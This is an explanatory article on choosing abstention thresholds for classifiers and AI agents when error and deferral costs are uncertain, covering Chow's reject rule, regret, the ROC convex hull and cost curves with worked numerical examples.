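# Setting abstention thresholds when the costs of errors and of deferral are unknown

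## What does a cost-based reject rule need to know?

Under a reject rule, an automated system decides some cases itself and passes the others on to someone else, usually a person. Researchers call this rejecting, abstaining or deferring. Engineers began developing these rules in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, so that a machine could reject a doubtful letter instead of guessing. The question of when to reject a case has come up again with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They run commands, edit files and move money, and some of these actions are hard to undo.

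Under the classical reject rule, a system should act when the expected cost of a wrong decision is lower than the cost of handing the case over. This rule is optimal under its assumptions, but someone has to supply the costs of an error and of a handover, and people often know them only within wide ranges. An agent's owner may be able to say only that a bad mistake would cost between $100 and $100,000.

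### One action and one person to ask

Suppose an agent that maintains a customer database flags a record as a duplicate. It can delete the record immediately or ask an employee to check first. Under the protocol in *A2H* (2026), which covers how agents should contact people, an agent asks when its confidence in the next action falls below a preset level. It also asks before irreversible steps, such as deleting a whole database, however confident it is. The cost-based rule is one way to choose the preset level.

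Let e be the error probability, the chance that the agent's best available decision on this case is wrong. Let C be the error cost, the loss from a wrong decision, and d the deferral cost, the loss from passing the case on, which here is the employee's time and some delay. The expected cost of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. The agent also has to be calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, its decisions should be wrong in about 2% of the cases where it puts e at 2%.

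Suppose a wrong deletion costs C = $500, a correct deletion costs nothing, and a check by the employee costs d = $5. If the probability of error is e, deleting has an expected cost of eC, while deferring costs d regardless of e. The agent should therefore delete when eC is below d. Dividing by C gives the usual form of the rule, which is to defer when e exceeds d/C, or 1% in this example. If e is 0.4%, deleting costs $2 on average, so the agent should delete the record. If e is 3%, deleting costs $15 on average, so it should defer and pay $5 for the check. The quantity d/C is called the cost ratio, r, and is the error probability at which acting and deferring have the same expected cost.

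This is Chow's rule. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct recognitions to design an optimal character reader, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, derives the rule for a machine that assigns map symbols to one of K classes. The loss is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong one and c for a deferral. Given the measurements on a symbol, the expected loss of naming class k is one minus the probability of class k. The total loss is an average over symbols, so choosing the option with the lowest expected loss for each symbol also minimises the total. The best label is the most probable class, which has expected loss e, and the machine should defer when e is at least c. Since Hjort sets the cost of an error to 1, his c is the ratio d/C.

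The most likely of K classes has a probability of at least 1/K, so the machine never defers if c, the cost of deferral relative to an error, is 1 − 1/K or more. With two classes, deferral stops being worthwhile once it costs half as much as an error. The rule doesn't need the exact probability of the top class. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that when c is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether that probability is above 0.8, so it is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

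Chow's rule assigns zero cost to a correct action, so the costs of error and deferral must each include any benefit that a correct action would have brought. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), a study of agents that turn clinical questions into database queries, scores a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −λ and a withheld one as 0. Under this scoring, it is best to deliver an answer when its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). Compared with a correct answer, withholding loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + λ points, so d is 1 and C is 1 + λ. With λ at 9, the agent should withhold whenever the probability of error, e, exceeds 10%.

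The rule also assumes that the person asked is always right. After a failure, the robot in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) either carries out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or asks a human one question. The human's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. A wrong repair costs 10 units and a question costs 3. If the human were always right, the robot should ask whenever its probability of error exceeded 30%. With this human the threshold rises to about 41%, because the answer is sometimes uninformative or wrong. If a question costs 6, the threshold is 76%, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask. When the human can err, d has to include the expected cost of the human's mistakes, so it is no longer independent of C.

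### What the size of the costs decides

If both costs in the database example were multiplied by a thousand, so that a check cost $5,000 and an error $500,000, the threshold would still be 1%. An owner who cannot put a price on either, but is confident that an error is a hundred times as bad as a check, can therefore set the threshold.

The loss from a mistaken threshold depends on the absolute size of the costs. The usual measure is regret, the cost of a choice minus the cost of the choice that would have been best given the true costs. *StateComp* (2026), on agents that learn when to compress the record of their earlier steps, calculates the loss from a wrong choice in the same way, subtracting the smaller conditional cost from the larger. An agent that acts when it should have deferred loses eC − d, and one that defers when it should have acted loses d − eC. Both expressions equal C times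 the distance between e and r. Acting at an error probability of 3% therefore loses $10 with the original costs and $10,000 with the larger ones, though the threshold is the same.

If the owner believes an error costs $100 when it really costs $500, the threshold rises to 5%, and every case with e between 1% and 5% goes through without a check, at a regret of up to $20 each. If the owner believes an error costs $2,500, the threshold drops to 0.2%, and cases between 0.2% and 1% go to the employee needlessly, at a regret of up to $4 each. Cases outside those bands are still handled correctly. The damage from a wrong threshold therefore depends largely on how many cases fall between it and the right one, and a system whose error probabilities are nearly all either tiny or large loses little. A needless deferral loses at most d, here $5, while acting on a case that should have been deferred can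 lose almost all of C. Methods that try to limit the worst regret are built around this asymmetry.

### One ranking, cut in different places

Many organisations would rather set a target than name a deferral cost. For example, they may require that the system be wrong in at most 1% of the cases it decides, or that it defer at most one case in five. This appears to avoid the need to know the cost, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) examines how far it does.

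Franc and colleagues compared three formulations. The cost-based one extends Chow's from equal losses for all errors to arbitrary losses. The bounded-error formulation (their "bounded-improvement model") caps the average loss among decided cases and maximizes coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself. The bounded-deferral formulation ("bounded-abstention") sets a minimum coverage and minimizes the average loss among decided cases. They proved that all three lead to the same form of rule. For each case, the system finds the best available decision and calculates its conditional risk, the expected loss given what the system knows about the case. It acts if the risk is below a threshold, defers if the risk is above it, and acts with some fixed probability if the risk is exactly at the threshold.

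If a system acts on a case with a 5% risk of error and defers on an equally common case with a 2% risk, swapping the two decisions reduces errors without changing coverage. So any sensible rule ranks cases by risk and defers on those above some threshold. The formulations of the problem differ only in where they set that threshold.

Take 1,000 proposed deletions in five groups of 200, with error probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20%.

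| What the owner fixes | Where the cut falls | Share the agent decides | Errors among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 per deferral, $500 per error | 1% | 40% | 0.3% |
| At most 1% errors among decided cases | 5%, acting on a tenth of that group | 62% | 1.0% |
| At most 20% of cases deferred | anywhere from 5% to 20% | 80% | 1.9% |

A 1% threshold applies to each case separately, whereas a 1% error target applies to the average, so very safe cases can offset risky ones. Each target also implies a deferral cost without stating it. Acting on a case with a 5% chance of a $500 error means accepting an expected loss of $25, which only makes sense if a deferral costs at least $25. In the table, the error target implies a deferral cost of $25 and the cap on deferrals implies one between $25 and $100, but the employee's time costs only $5. The algorithm in *Binary Classification with Bounded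 Abstention Rate* (2019) uses this correspondence. To respect a cap on deferrals, it searches by bisection for the fixed deferral cost that has the same optimal solution.

The deferral cost d is needed only to set the threshold, not to rank the cases. Any score that orders the cases correctly will work, so a developer can build the ranking once and let whoever deploys the system set the threshold. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) takes a similar approach with a guard model that routes each action an agent proposes to execution, to a human or to refusal. A single threshold adapts the same trained model to deployments with different tolerance for risk.

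All this assumes that the loss from each kind of error is known. When every error costs the same C, conditional risk is eC, and C does not affect the ordering. When errors have different costs and nobody knows them, the ordering is in doubt. Suppose a deletion has an e of 2% and an error cost of $500, while a bank transfer has an e of 0.1% and an error cost somewhere between $1,000 and $100,000. The deletion's risk is $10, but the transfer's is anywhere from $1 to $100, so no one can say which the agent should hand over first. Capping the number of deferrals does not help, since, as *MOBA* (2019) notes of two-class problems, such a cap removes the need to know the deferral cost but not the misclassification costs. Replacing the error costs with a separate ceiling on errors for each class does not help either. Hjort shows, with Jon Helgeland, that the optimal rule then has a separate multiplier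 for every class, and he calls finding the multipliers "not a trivial task".

Ranking predictions by error probability alone can still help when costs vary. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) assigns each example its own error cost and reports that setting aside the least confident predictions first generally lowered the cost-weighted error on all five datasets tested. This is somewhat reassuring when costs vary moderately, but it is little evidence about an agent for which one error in a thousand costs more than all the others combined.

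### Unknown costs and unknown probabilities

Costs are unknown for several reasons. Some harms have no price, and Franc and colleagues observe that a deferral cost is hard to set when errors and deferrals are measured in different physical units, such as injuries and minutes of staff time. Costs also vary from case to case. If half of an agent's errors would cost $100 and half $900, the average is $500 and the threshold for a $5 check is 1%, but the right thresholds are 5% for the $100 errors and about 0.6% for the $900 errors. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) also distinguishes a threshold based on the mean cost of failure from one set for each task, in a model of when an agent is preferable to a chat assistant. Deferral costs can vary too, and Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, allows the cost of consulting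 an expert to depend on the case. Finally, costs change over time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a question to a human costs an answer fee plus the expected wait, so a $2 fee and ten periods of waiting at 30 cents each come to $5. If the person becomes half as available, the expected wait doubles and the same question costs $8. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds that human attention is finite and every escalation uses some of it, which would make the next deferral more expensive than the last.

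Not knowing the costs is a different problem from not knowing e, the probability of error, but both can cause the same mistakes. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The reject rule compares eC, the expected cost of an error, with d, the cost of deferring, so an agent that reports half the true e makes the same decisions as one whose owner sets C at half its true value. In both cases the agent still ranks cases correctly by their probability of error but has the threshold in the wrong place, which is why *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) treats ranking and calibration as separate goals.

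An owner can check probabilities by logging decisions and counting how many were wrong, but incident records help less with costs, because the most expensive errors are usually the rarest. A review of ten thousand past deletions might well show that the cases the agent gave a 1% chance of going wrong went wrong 2% of the time. It would probably not settle whether losing the wrong customer's record costs $100 or $10,000. If a check costs $5, the threshold would be 5% at the lower figure and 0.05% at the higher one.

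## How does the ROC convex hull find candidate thresholds before the costs are known?

An owner who doesn't know whether a wrong deletion costs $100 or $10,000 can still rule out some systems and thresholds, because a competitor beats them whatever the costs are. The ROC convex hull, which Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett developed between 1997 and 2001, identifies these. Their fullest account is *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001). In fraud detection, one of their main examples, they observe that costs change with staffing and reimbursement and that the amount of fraud changes every month, so a system tuned to one set of costs may soon be the wrong one.

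### Two error rates and a plot

The method applies to systems that sort cases into two classes. The positive class is usually the one that calls for action, such as a fraudulent account. Suppose a detector screens 600 accounts, of which 100 are fraudulent, with these results:

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 55 | 475 |

The true positive rate (TP) is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 45 of 100, or 45%. The false positive rate (FP) is the share of negatives that it flags, here 25 of 500, or 5%. Each rate concerns only one class, so neither depends on how common fraud is, but accuracy does. If honest accounts outnumbered fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

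ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory. An ROC plot has FP on the horizontal axis and TP on the vertical axis, and each detector is a point on it. The detector above is at (5%, 45%). A perfect detector is at the top left corner, one that flags nothing is at the bottom left, and one that flags everything is at the top right. A detector that guesses at random is on the diagonal between the last two.

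Most systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and the ROC curve plots one against the other across all thresholds. Each threshold defines a separate classifier, so we can use the convex hull to compare thresholds as well as systems.

### Lines of equal cost

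Moving from one point on the plot to another that is higher and further right catches more positives and raises more false alarms. The saving per case is the share of positives, times the cost of a false negative, times the rise in TP. The added expense is the share of negatives, times the cost of a false positive, times the rise in FP. The two balance when

rise in TP / rise in FP = (false positive cost × share of negatives) / (false negative cost × share of positives).

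Any two points joined by a line of this slope therefore have the same expected cost. Provost and Fawcett call such a line an iso-performance line. Among parallel lines, those nearer the top left corner have lower expected costs. A developer can measure the points now and work out the slope later, because the points depend only on the systems and the slope only on the costs and the mix of cases.

As with Chow's rule, the costs affect the slope only through their ratio. The slope also rises when fraud becomes rarer, just as it does when a missed fraud costs less. In Provost and Fawcett's example, there are five negatives for every positive. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5. If a false negative costs 25 times as much as a false positive, the slope is 5/25, or 1/5.

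### Taking the hull

Suppose the fraud team has two more detectors. The one above is strict, at (5%, 45%), and the new ones are a middle detector at (25%, 65%) and a loose one at (45%, 95%). The middle detector looks like a reasonable compromise because it catches more fraud than the strict one and raises fewer false alarms than the loose one.

The method has four steps:

1. Plot every detector, along with the two corners for flagging nothing and flagging everything, which are always available.
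2. Draw the upper boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. It is like a string pulled tight over the top of them. Here it runs from the bottom left corner to the strict detector, then to the loose one, then to the top right corner.
3. Discard whatever lies underneath. The string passes over FP = 25% at a TP of 70%, so the middle detector, at 65%, goes.
4. Once the costs are available, calculate the slope and slide a line with that slope down from the top left until it touches the hull. The corner it touches is the cheapest option.

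The table gives the total cost of each option over the 600 accounts, counting a false alarm as 1.

| Option | A miss costs 1 (slope 5) | A miss costs 4 (slope 1.25) | A miss costs 25 (slope 1/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Strict | **80** | **245** | 1,400 |
| Middle | 160 | 265 | 1,000 |
| Loose | 230 | **245** | **350** |
| Flag everything | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The middle detector is never the best choice, whatever the costs. Compared with the strict detector, it adds 20 points of TP and 20 points of FP, so it is better only if the slope is below 1. The loose detector adds another 30 points of TP and another 20 of FP, so the middle one is better than the loose one only if the slope is above 1.5. The middle detector would therefore be best only if the slope were both below 1 and above 1.5, which is impossible.

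Provost and Fawcett prove that a classifier is optimal for some costs and class mix if and only if it lies on the hull. If a point is under the hull, the iso-performance line through it also crosses the hull, and at least one end of the segment it crosses lies on a better line. Conversely, the hull gets flatter from left to right, so each corner joins a steeper segment to a flatter one. That corner has the lowest expected cost when the slope of the iso-performance lines is between the slopes of those two segments. With five honest accounts per fraudulent one, the strict detector is best when a miss costs between about 0.6 and 4 times as much as a false alarm, and the loose one is best when it costs between 4 and 55 times as much.

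A single system's ROC curve can also dip below its own hull, which means the system's score ranks some cases badly. Replacing the dip with a straight line is closely related to recalibrating the score.

### When the costs are a range

If the costs are known only as ranges, the slope is also a range. Provost and Fawcett take a false alarm that costs between $10 and $20 and a missed positive that costs between $200 and $250, again with five negatives per positive. The lowest slope combines the lowest false alarm cost with the highest miss cost, which gives 5 × 10/250 = 1/5. The highest slope combines $20 with $200, which gives 5 × 20/200 = 1/2. Only thresholds on the part of the hull between these slopes remain candidates. In their plot, that part comes from a single classifier, so the uncertainty affects only the fine tuning of its threshold. With slopes from 1/2 to 3, three classifiers are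 each best for part of the range.

An agent's choice between acting and deferring can be shown on the same plot. A positive is a case the agent would get wrong, and flagging a case means deferring it. A needless deferral costs d more than acting, and a wrong action costs C − d more than deferring, because deferring would have cost d. The slope is then d × (share of right decisions) / ((C − d) × (share of wrong decisions)). A line with this slope touches the hull at the threshold d/C, which is also the threshold Chow's rule gives.

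Take again the 1,000 proposed deletions, in five equal groups with error probabilities from 0.1% to 20%. On average about 55 of them would be wrong. If the agent's probabilities are calibrated and a check costs $5, all six possible settings lie on the hull:

| Cases deferred, riskiest first | Wrong deletions caught (TP) | Right deletions deferred (FP) | Best if a wrong deletion costs |
|---|---|---|---|
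| 0 | 0% | 0% | under $25 |
| 200 | 72% | 17% | $25 to $100 |
| 400 | 91% | 37% | $100 to $250 |
| 600 | 98% | 58% | $250 to $1,000 |
| 800 | 99.6% | 79% | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | over $5,000 |

If the owner puts the cost between $300 and $900, a single setting is best across the whole range, and no better estimate is needed. Every setting from deferring 400 cases to deferring all of them remains a candidate if the owner can only say that the cost lies between $100 and $10,000. The hull does not rank these candidates, so choosing between them takes a further principle, such as keeping the worst possible regret small.

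### Mixing classifiers

The points on the hull's straight segments are also achievable. If the fraud team flips a fair coin for each account and uses the strict detector on heads and the loose one on tails, the average FP is 25% and the average TP is 70%. The middle detector has the same FP but a TP of only 65%. Scott, Niranjan and Prager (*Realisable Classifiers*, 1998) prove that one can reach any point on the line between two classifiers by choosing the coin's weighting.

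They also tested this on artificial data, thyroid diagnoses and satellite images. Each time, they drew the hull on one set of data and ran the mixed classifiers on another, and the results followed the predicted hull. They judged the fit by comparing plots and did not report a numerical measure of the error.

Mixing is never necessary for minimising expected cost, because some corner of the hull always does at least as well. It helps when there is a limit, such as a cap on false alarms or on the number of cases staff can check. Provost and Fawcett describe two ways of ranking 100 cases, half of them positive. One puts 20 certain positives at the top, the other puts 20 certain negatives at the bottom, and both order the rest at random. If staff can check 20 cases, the first ranking finds 20 positives and the second finds 12.5 on average. If they can check 80, the first finds 42.5 on average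 and the second finds all 50. A developer who builds one ranking and lets whoever deploys the system choose the cutoff may therefore have built the wrong ranking for that cutoff.

At 50 cases the two rankings tie, with about 31 positives each. Flipping a coin to choose between the first ranking's top 20 and the second's top 80 also selects 50 cases on average, including 35 positives. However, two identical cases can then be treated differently, and Provost and Fawcett acknowledge that a system that interpolates like this is harder to understand.

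They build this into a hybrid classifier, which they had already presented in Provost and Fawcett (1998), *Robust Classification Systems for Imprecise Environments*. It stores the classifiers at the corners of the hull and has one control, the false positive rate. Once the costs and class mix are known, the operator sets this rate to match the best point on the hull. For any costs and class mix, the hybrid is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best of its component classifiers, though it may still be far from the best classifier anyone could build. A new classifier can be discarded unless it extends the hull.

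Provost and Fawcett add that an operator who never learns the exact costs can tune the hybrid by feedback, turning it down when it raises too many false alarms and up when it presents too few cases. This seems reasonable for fraud, where both kinds of error are frequent, but it is much less useful for an agent whose worst mistakes are too rare to provide feedback.

### How often does one classifier win everywhere?

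The hybrid would be unnecessary if one classifier were usually best whatever the costs. Provost and Fawcett drew on two earlier studies to test this. Andrew Bradley had plotted ROC curves for six learning algorithms on six medical datasets, and no algorithm's curve formed the whole hull on any of them. *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998) used ten public datasets, each with at least 250 examples and each hard enough that decision trees were less than 95% accurate. It compared decision trees, "bagged" trees that combine many trees, naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) and several versions of nearest neighbours, which labels a case by its most similar examples. Only the vehicle dataset had a single algorithm that was best whatever the costs.

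On a dataset of road images, naive Bayes was best at slopes below 0.38 and bagged trees were best above it. With five negatives per positive, the switch comes when a miss costs about 13 times as much as a false alarm. On a satellite dataset, the best choice switched six times among four classifiers as the slope rose.

This is good evidence that the best classifier often depends on the costs, but weaker evidence that the choice matters much, because the comparison counts where the curves cross and does not measure how much money the wrong choice would lose. Provost and Fawcett say some of the curves were very close. Some of the switches on the satellite data cover such narrow ranges of slope that they may be noise.

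### Combined detectors, small samples and many classes

The hull is the limit of what a team can achieve by picking or mixing classifiers, but combining their outputs can sometimes do better. Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007) prove in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* that if detectors make their errors independently within each class, flagging only the cases that all of them flag gives a point above the hull. Suppose two such detectors each flag 70% of positives and 20% of negatives. Both will flag the same case for 49% of positives and 4% of negatives. Mixing one of them with "flag nothing" to flag 4% of negatives would catch only 14% of positives.

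Barreno and colleagues also give conditions under which the hull is optimal, mainly that whenever a stricter classifier flags a case, all the looser ones flag it too. Different thresholds on a single score always meet this condition, so the hull is a sensible tool for an agent with one confidence score. If an agent has several independent monitors, the hull may leave useful information unused. But finding the best combination gets harder as monitors are added, because the team needs to know how often each pattern of flags occurs in each class, and ten monitors can produce 1,024 patterns.

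Provost and Fawcett assume good estimates of TP and FP. In the deletion example, going from 600 deferrals to 800 catches one more error on average. More than a third of samples of this size would contain no error in that group of 200, and the extra deferrals would then look pointless however much a wrong deletion cost. The estimate is weakest where errors are most expensive, because there the hull depends on the rarest cases. The hull also keeps the points that did best on the sample, so it tends to favour lucky ones. Checking it on fresh data, as Scott and colleagues did, helps reduce this bias but cannot supply errors that the sample lacks.

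The method also assumes that all errors of the same type cost the same. Provost and Fawcett suggest repeating examples in proportion to their cost, but this does not help an owner who does not know how the costs of a deletion and a bank transfer compare.

A system with Q classes can mistake each class for any of the Q − 1 others, which gives Q(Q − 1) error rates, or 6 for three classes and 90 for ten. In *Note on the location of optimal classifiers in n-dimensional ROC space*, Srinivasan (1999) showed that the optimal classifiers still lie on a convex hull, though it has too many dimensions to draw. In *Multi-class ROC analysis from a multi-objective optimisation perspective*, Everson and Fieldsend (2005) looked instead for every setting that no other setting beats on all the error rates at once, which is a looser test than lying on the hull. Their search on an artificial problem with three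 classes and 300 examples, using a nearest-neighbour classifier, ended with about 7,500 combinations of settings and costs. Choosing among them by cost would require five cost ratios, compared with one for a two-class problem.

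## What do cost curves show that ROC curves hide?

The ROC convex hull identifies the classifiers that could have the lowest expected cost, but an ROC plot makes it hard to judge how much worse a wrong choice would be. To read a classifier's cost off the plot, you draw an iso-performance line through its point and measure where the line crosses a diagonal, then repeat this for every other set of costs. Chris Drummond and Robert Holte found ROC plots hard to interpret while building an oil spill detector. In *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost*, they proposed a plot with costs on the horizontal axis and the resulting loss on the vertical axis. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) gives the fullest account of this plot.

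### The two axes

Suppose first that every error costs 1, so expected cost is the error rate. A classifier's error rate is its false positive rate (FP) when all cases are negative, and its false negative rate (FN), the share of positives it misses, or 1 − TP, when all are positive. Between these extremes, the error rate changes in a straight line as the share of positives rises.

With unequal costs, the expected cost per case is

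FN × (share of positives × cost of a miss) + FP × (share of negatives × cost of a false alarm).

The worst possible classifier gets every case wrong, so its FN and FP are both 1 and it costs the sum of the two brackets. Drummond and Holte divide by that sum. The result, the normalised expected cost, runs from 0 for a perfect classifier to 1 for one that is always wrong. The horizontal axis is the first bracket divided by the same sum:

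PC(+) = (share of positives × cost of a miss) / (share of positives × cost of a miss + share of negatives × cost of a false alarm).

"PC" stands for "probability times cost". PC(+) is the fraction of the worst possible loss that would come from positives. With five honest accounts per fraudulent one, it is 1/6 if both errors cost the same and 25/30, or 0.83, if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. Substituting it into the formula gives

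normalised expected cost = FN × PC(+) + FP × (1 − PC(+)) = FP + (FN − FP) × PC(+).

A classifier is plotted as a straight line from FP on the left edge, where PC(+) is 0, to FN on the right edge, where PC(+) is 1, so a developer can draw it without knowing any costs. In *What ROC Curves Can't Do (and Cost Curves Can)*, Drummond and Holte explain that they derived the PC(+) axis by converting the iso-performance line's slope, which ranges from zero to infinity, to a value between 0 and 1. A slope of S becomes a PC(+) of 1/(1 + S).

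### One classifier by hand

One of Drummond and Holte's example classifiers has an FP of 0.35 and a TP of 0.7, so its FN is 0.3. Its line starts at 0.35 and falls to 0.30, and its cost is 0.35 − 0.05 × PC(+). Two policies need no classifier. Always predicting negative gives no false positives but misses every positive, so its line rises from 0 to 1 and its cost is PC(+). Always predicting positive has a cost of 1 − PC(+).

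| PC(+) | Classifier | Always no | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | **0.20** | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | **0.33** | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | **0.325** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | **0.32** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.80 | **0.20** |

The classifier beats "always no" when 0.35 − 0.05 × PC(+) is less than PC(+), so PC(+) must be above 0.35/1.05, or about 0.33. It beats "always yes" when PC(+) is below 0.65/0.95, or about 0.68. The classifier is worth using only between these two values, an interval Drummond and Holte call the operating range. If the classes are equally common, the range covers cases where a miss costs between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much as a false alarm. With five negatives per positive, it covers cases where a miss costs between 2.5 and about 11 times as much.

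Hilden and Glasziou (1996) drew a similar plot earlier for medical decisions. Their paper, *Regret graphs, diagnostic uncertainty and youdens index*, plots expected regret against the probability that a patient has a disease. Suppose leaving a sick patient untreated loses 90 units and treating a healthy one loses 10. At a disease probability of p, not treating has an expected regret of 90p and treating has one of 10(1 − p). The lower of the two lines rises to a peak of 9 at p = 10% and then falls, so these graphs are also called tent graphs. A free test with the error rates above has an expected regret of 3.5 + 23.5p, which is lower than both lines for p between about 5% and 19%. At the peak, the test reduces the regret from 9 to 5.85, a fall of 35%. This equals TP − FP, known as Youden's index, which Hilden and Glasziou show is always the largest proportional reduction in expected regret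 that a test can achieve.

Drawing a regret graph requires the exact costs, which Hilden and Glasziou note vary between patients, so each patient has a different graph. A cost curve is the same graph, but its horizontal axis includes the costs, so one plot works for every patient.

### From the hull to the lower envelope

Every point on an ROC plot becomes a line on a cost plot, and every line becomes a point. Take the fraud team's three detectors again. The strict one, with an FP of 5% and a TP of 45%, becomes a line from 0.05 to 0.55. The middle one runs from 0.25 to 0.35, and the loose one from 0.45 to 0.05. For any PC(+), the best choice is whichever line is lowest there. Joining those lowest stretches gives the lower envelope, the counterpart of the ROC convex hull:

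- up to a PC(+) of 0.10, flag nothing;
- from 0.10 to 0.44, use the strict detector;
- from 0.44 to 0.92, use the loose detector;
- above 0.92, flag everything.

Each corner of the hull becomes a stretch of the envelope, and each straight edge becomes a corner. The middle detector's line never touches the envelope. It comes closest at 0.44, where its cost is 0.294 and the cost of the other two is 0.272, so its cost is always at least 8% higher than that of the best choice. The hull also shows that the middle detector is never the best choice, but not how much higher its cost is.

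ROC plots can also mislead readers about where one classifier overtakes another. When two ROC curves cross, the better choice changes at the slope of the line that touches both curves, and that line may touch them far from the crossing. On a cost plot, the better choice changes where the two lower envelopes cross.

### Classifiers that lose to doing nothing

Drummond and Holte compared C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, with 1R, which builds a tree with a single question, on data about Japanese credit applications, with approved applications as the positives. Their lines cross at a PC(+) of 0.445. C4.5 has the lower expected cost below that point and 1R above it. Because 44.5% of the applications in the dataset are also positive, comparing plain error rates on that mix would have shown a tie and hidden that each classifier is better over a large part of the range. A German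 credit dataset from the same collection has 70% positives, and Drummond and Holte suspect that neither figure reflects how often people deserve credit.

On a dataset of sonar echoes, Drummond and Holte trained C4.5 many times, each time discarding a different share of one class from the training data. The lower envelope of the resulting trees never rises above 0.25, and it beats both trivial policies for PC(+) between 0.17 and 0.84. They then approximately reproduced part of a 1999 study by Pedro Domingos, which had tested methods at cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. One method, oversampling, duplicates training examples of one class, and on the sonar data it gave trees that were useful only between 0.28 and 0.75. Positives make up 53% of that dataset, so the 5:1 and 10:1 ratios correspond to a PC(+) of about 0.85 and 0.92 if misses are the more expensive error, or about 0.19 and 0.10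 if false alarms are. All four values are outside the useful range, so at those ratios it would have been better to ignore the trees and give every case the same answer. Discarding examples widened the range only to 0.25–0.82. Drummond and Holte stress that they are not singling out this study, and that the usual ways of reporting results make the problem easy to miss.

The range is also easy to misjudge from an ROC plot. People usually estimate it by eye from the lowest FP and the highest TP among the useful points. In one example this gives 0.05 to 0.94, but the real range is 0.14 to 0.85.

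On the same sonar data, Drummond and Holte set the threshold for naive Bayes from the operating conditions alone (the costs and class frequencies together), for example 0.2 when PC(+) was 0.2. The classifier performed well only when PC(+) was near 0.45, and it did considerably worse than a trivial policy below 0.2 and above 0.7. Picking the threshold with the lowest measured cost did much better, though that comparison somewhat overstates the benefit if the same data were used to choose the threshold and to score it.

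Jiang, Cukic and Menzies found the same weakness at the extremes in a 2008 study of programs that predict which software modules contain faults. Holte and Drummond describe the study in *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*. Many of the programs barely beat the trivial policies, especially when the risk was extremely high or low. Holte and Drummond also describe how Hoshino and colleagues compared a classifier with the existing policy at Canada's border agency, which was applying an expensive chemical test to every container it selected for inspection. They plotted the share of that policy's cost that the classifier would save, which is 1 − NC/PC(+), where NC is the classifier's normalised cost. Managers could read the saving without knowing the exact price of a test. An owner whose agent currently asks about everything could use the same kind of plot to show the value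 of letting it act.

### Reading an interval, and weighting it

On a cost plot, a range of costs becomes a vertical strip. With the ranges used earlier ($10 to $20 for a false alarm, $200 to $250 for a miss, and five negatives per positive), the strip runs from a PC(+) of 0.67 to 0.83. The loose detector has the lowest cost across the whole strip, and the plot also shows by how much. At 0.67, its cost is 0.18, compared with 0.38 for the strict detector.

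Choosing a model often requires knowing only whether PC(+) is above or below a single value. Holte and Drummond cite a 2010 comparison of landslide prediction models by Frattini and colleagues, in which one model was best for every PC(+) below 0.8 and another for every PC(+) above it. Costs and landslide frequencies are hard to estimate and vary greatly from place to place, but a planner only has to decide whether a place's PC(+) is above or below 0.8.

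When the curves cross inside the strip, choosing a classifier requires weighing the parts on either side of the crossing. Adams and Hand (1999), in *Comparing classifiers when the misallocation costs are uncertain*, propose asking an expert for the lowest plausible, highest plausible and most likely ratios between the two error costs. In their experience, experts find it natural to say that one error is, for example, three or five times as serious as the other. Adams and Hand convert the three ratios to an axis like PC(+), but built from the error costs alone, and draw a triangle over it with an area of 1 and its peak at the most likely value. They score each part of the axis +1 where classifier A has the lower cost and −1 where classifier B does, then average the scores using the triangle as weights to get the LC ("loss comparison") index. The index equals the weight on A's side minus the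 weight on B's, so +1 means that A has the lower cost at every ratio the expert considers possible, and −0.4 means that B has the lower cost over 70% of the weight.

They compared it with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a popular score equal to the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative.

| Data | How many times worse one error is (most likely value) | AUC | LC index | Weight on the preferred method |
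|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4 to 10 (7) | neural network 0.779, quadratic 0.778 | −1.0 | quadratic, 100% |
| Heart disease | 2 to 20 (16) | linear 0.831, quadratic 0.814 | 0.89 | quadratic, about 95% |
| Credit card marketing | 7 to 15 (11) | quadratic 0.724, neural network 0.710 | −0.4 | quadratic, 70% |
| Bank accounts | 5 to 10 (9) | linear 0.712, nearest neighbour 0.675 | −0.64 | linear, 82% |

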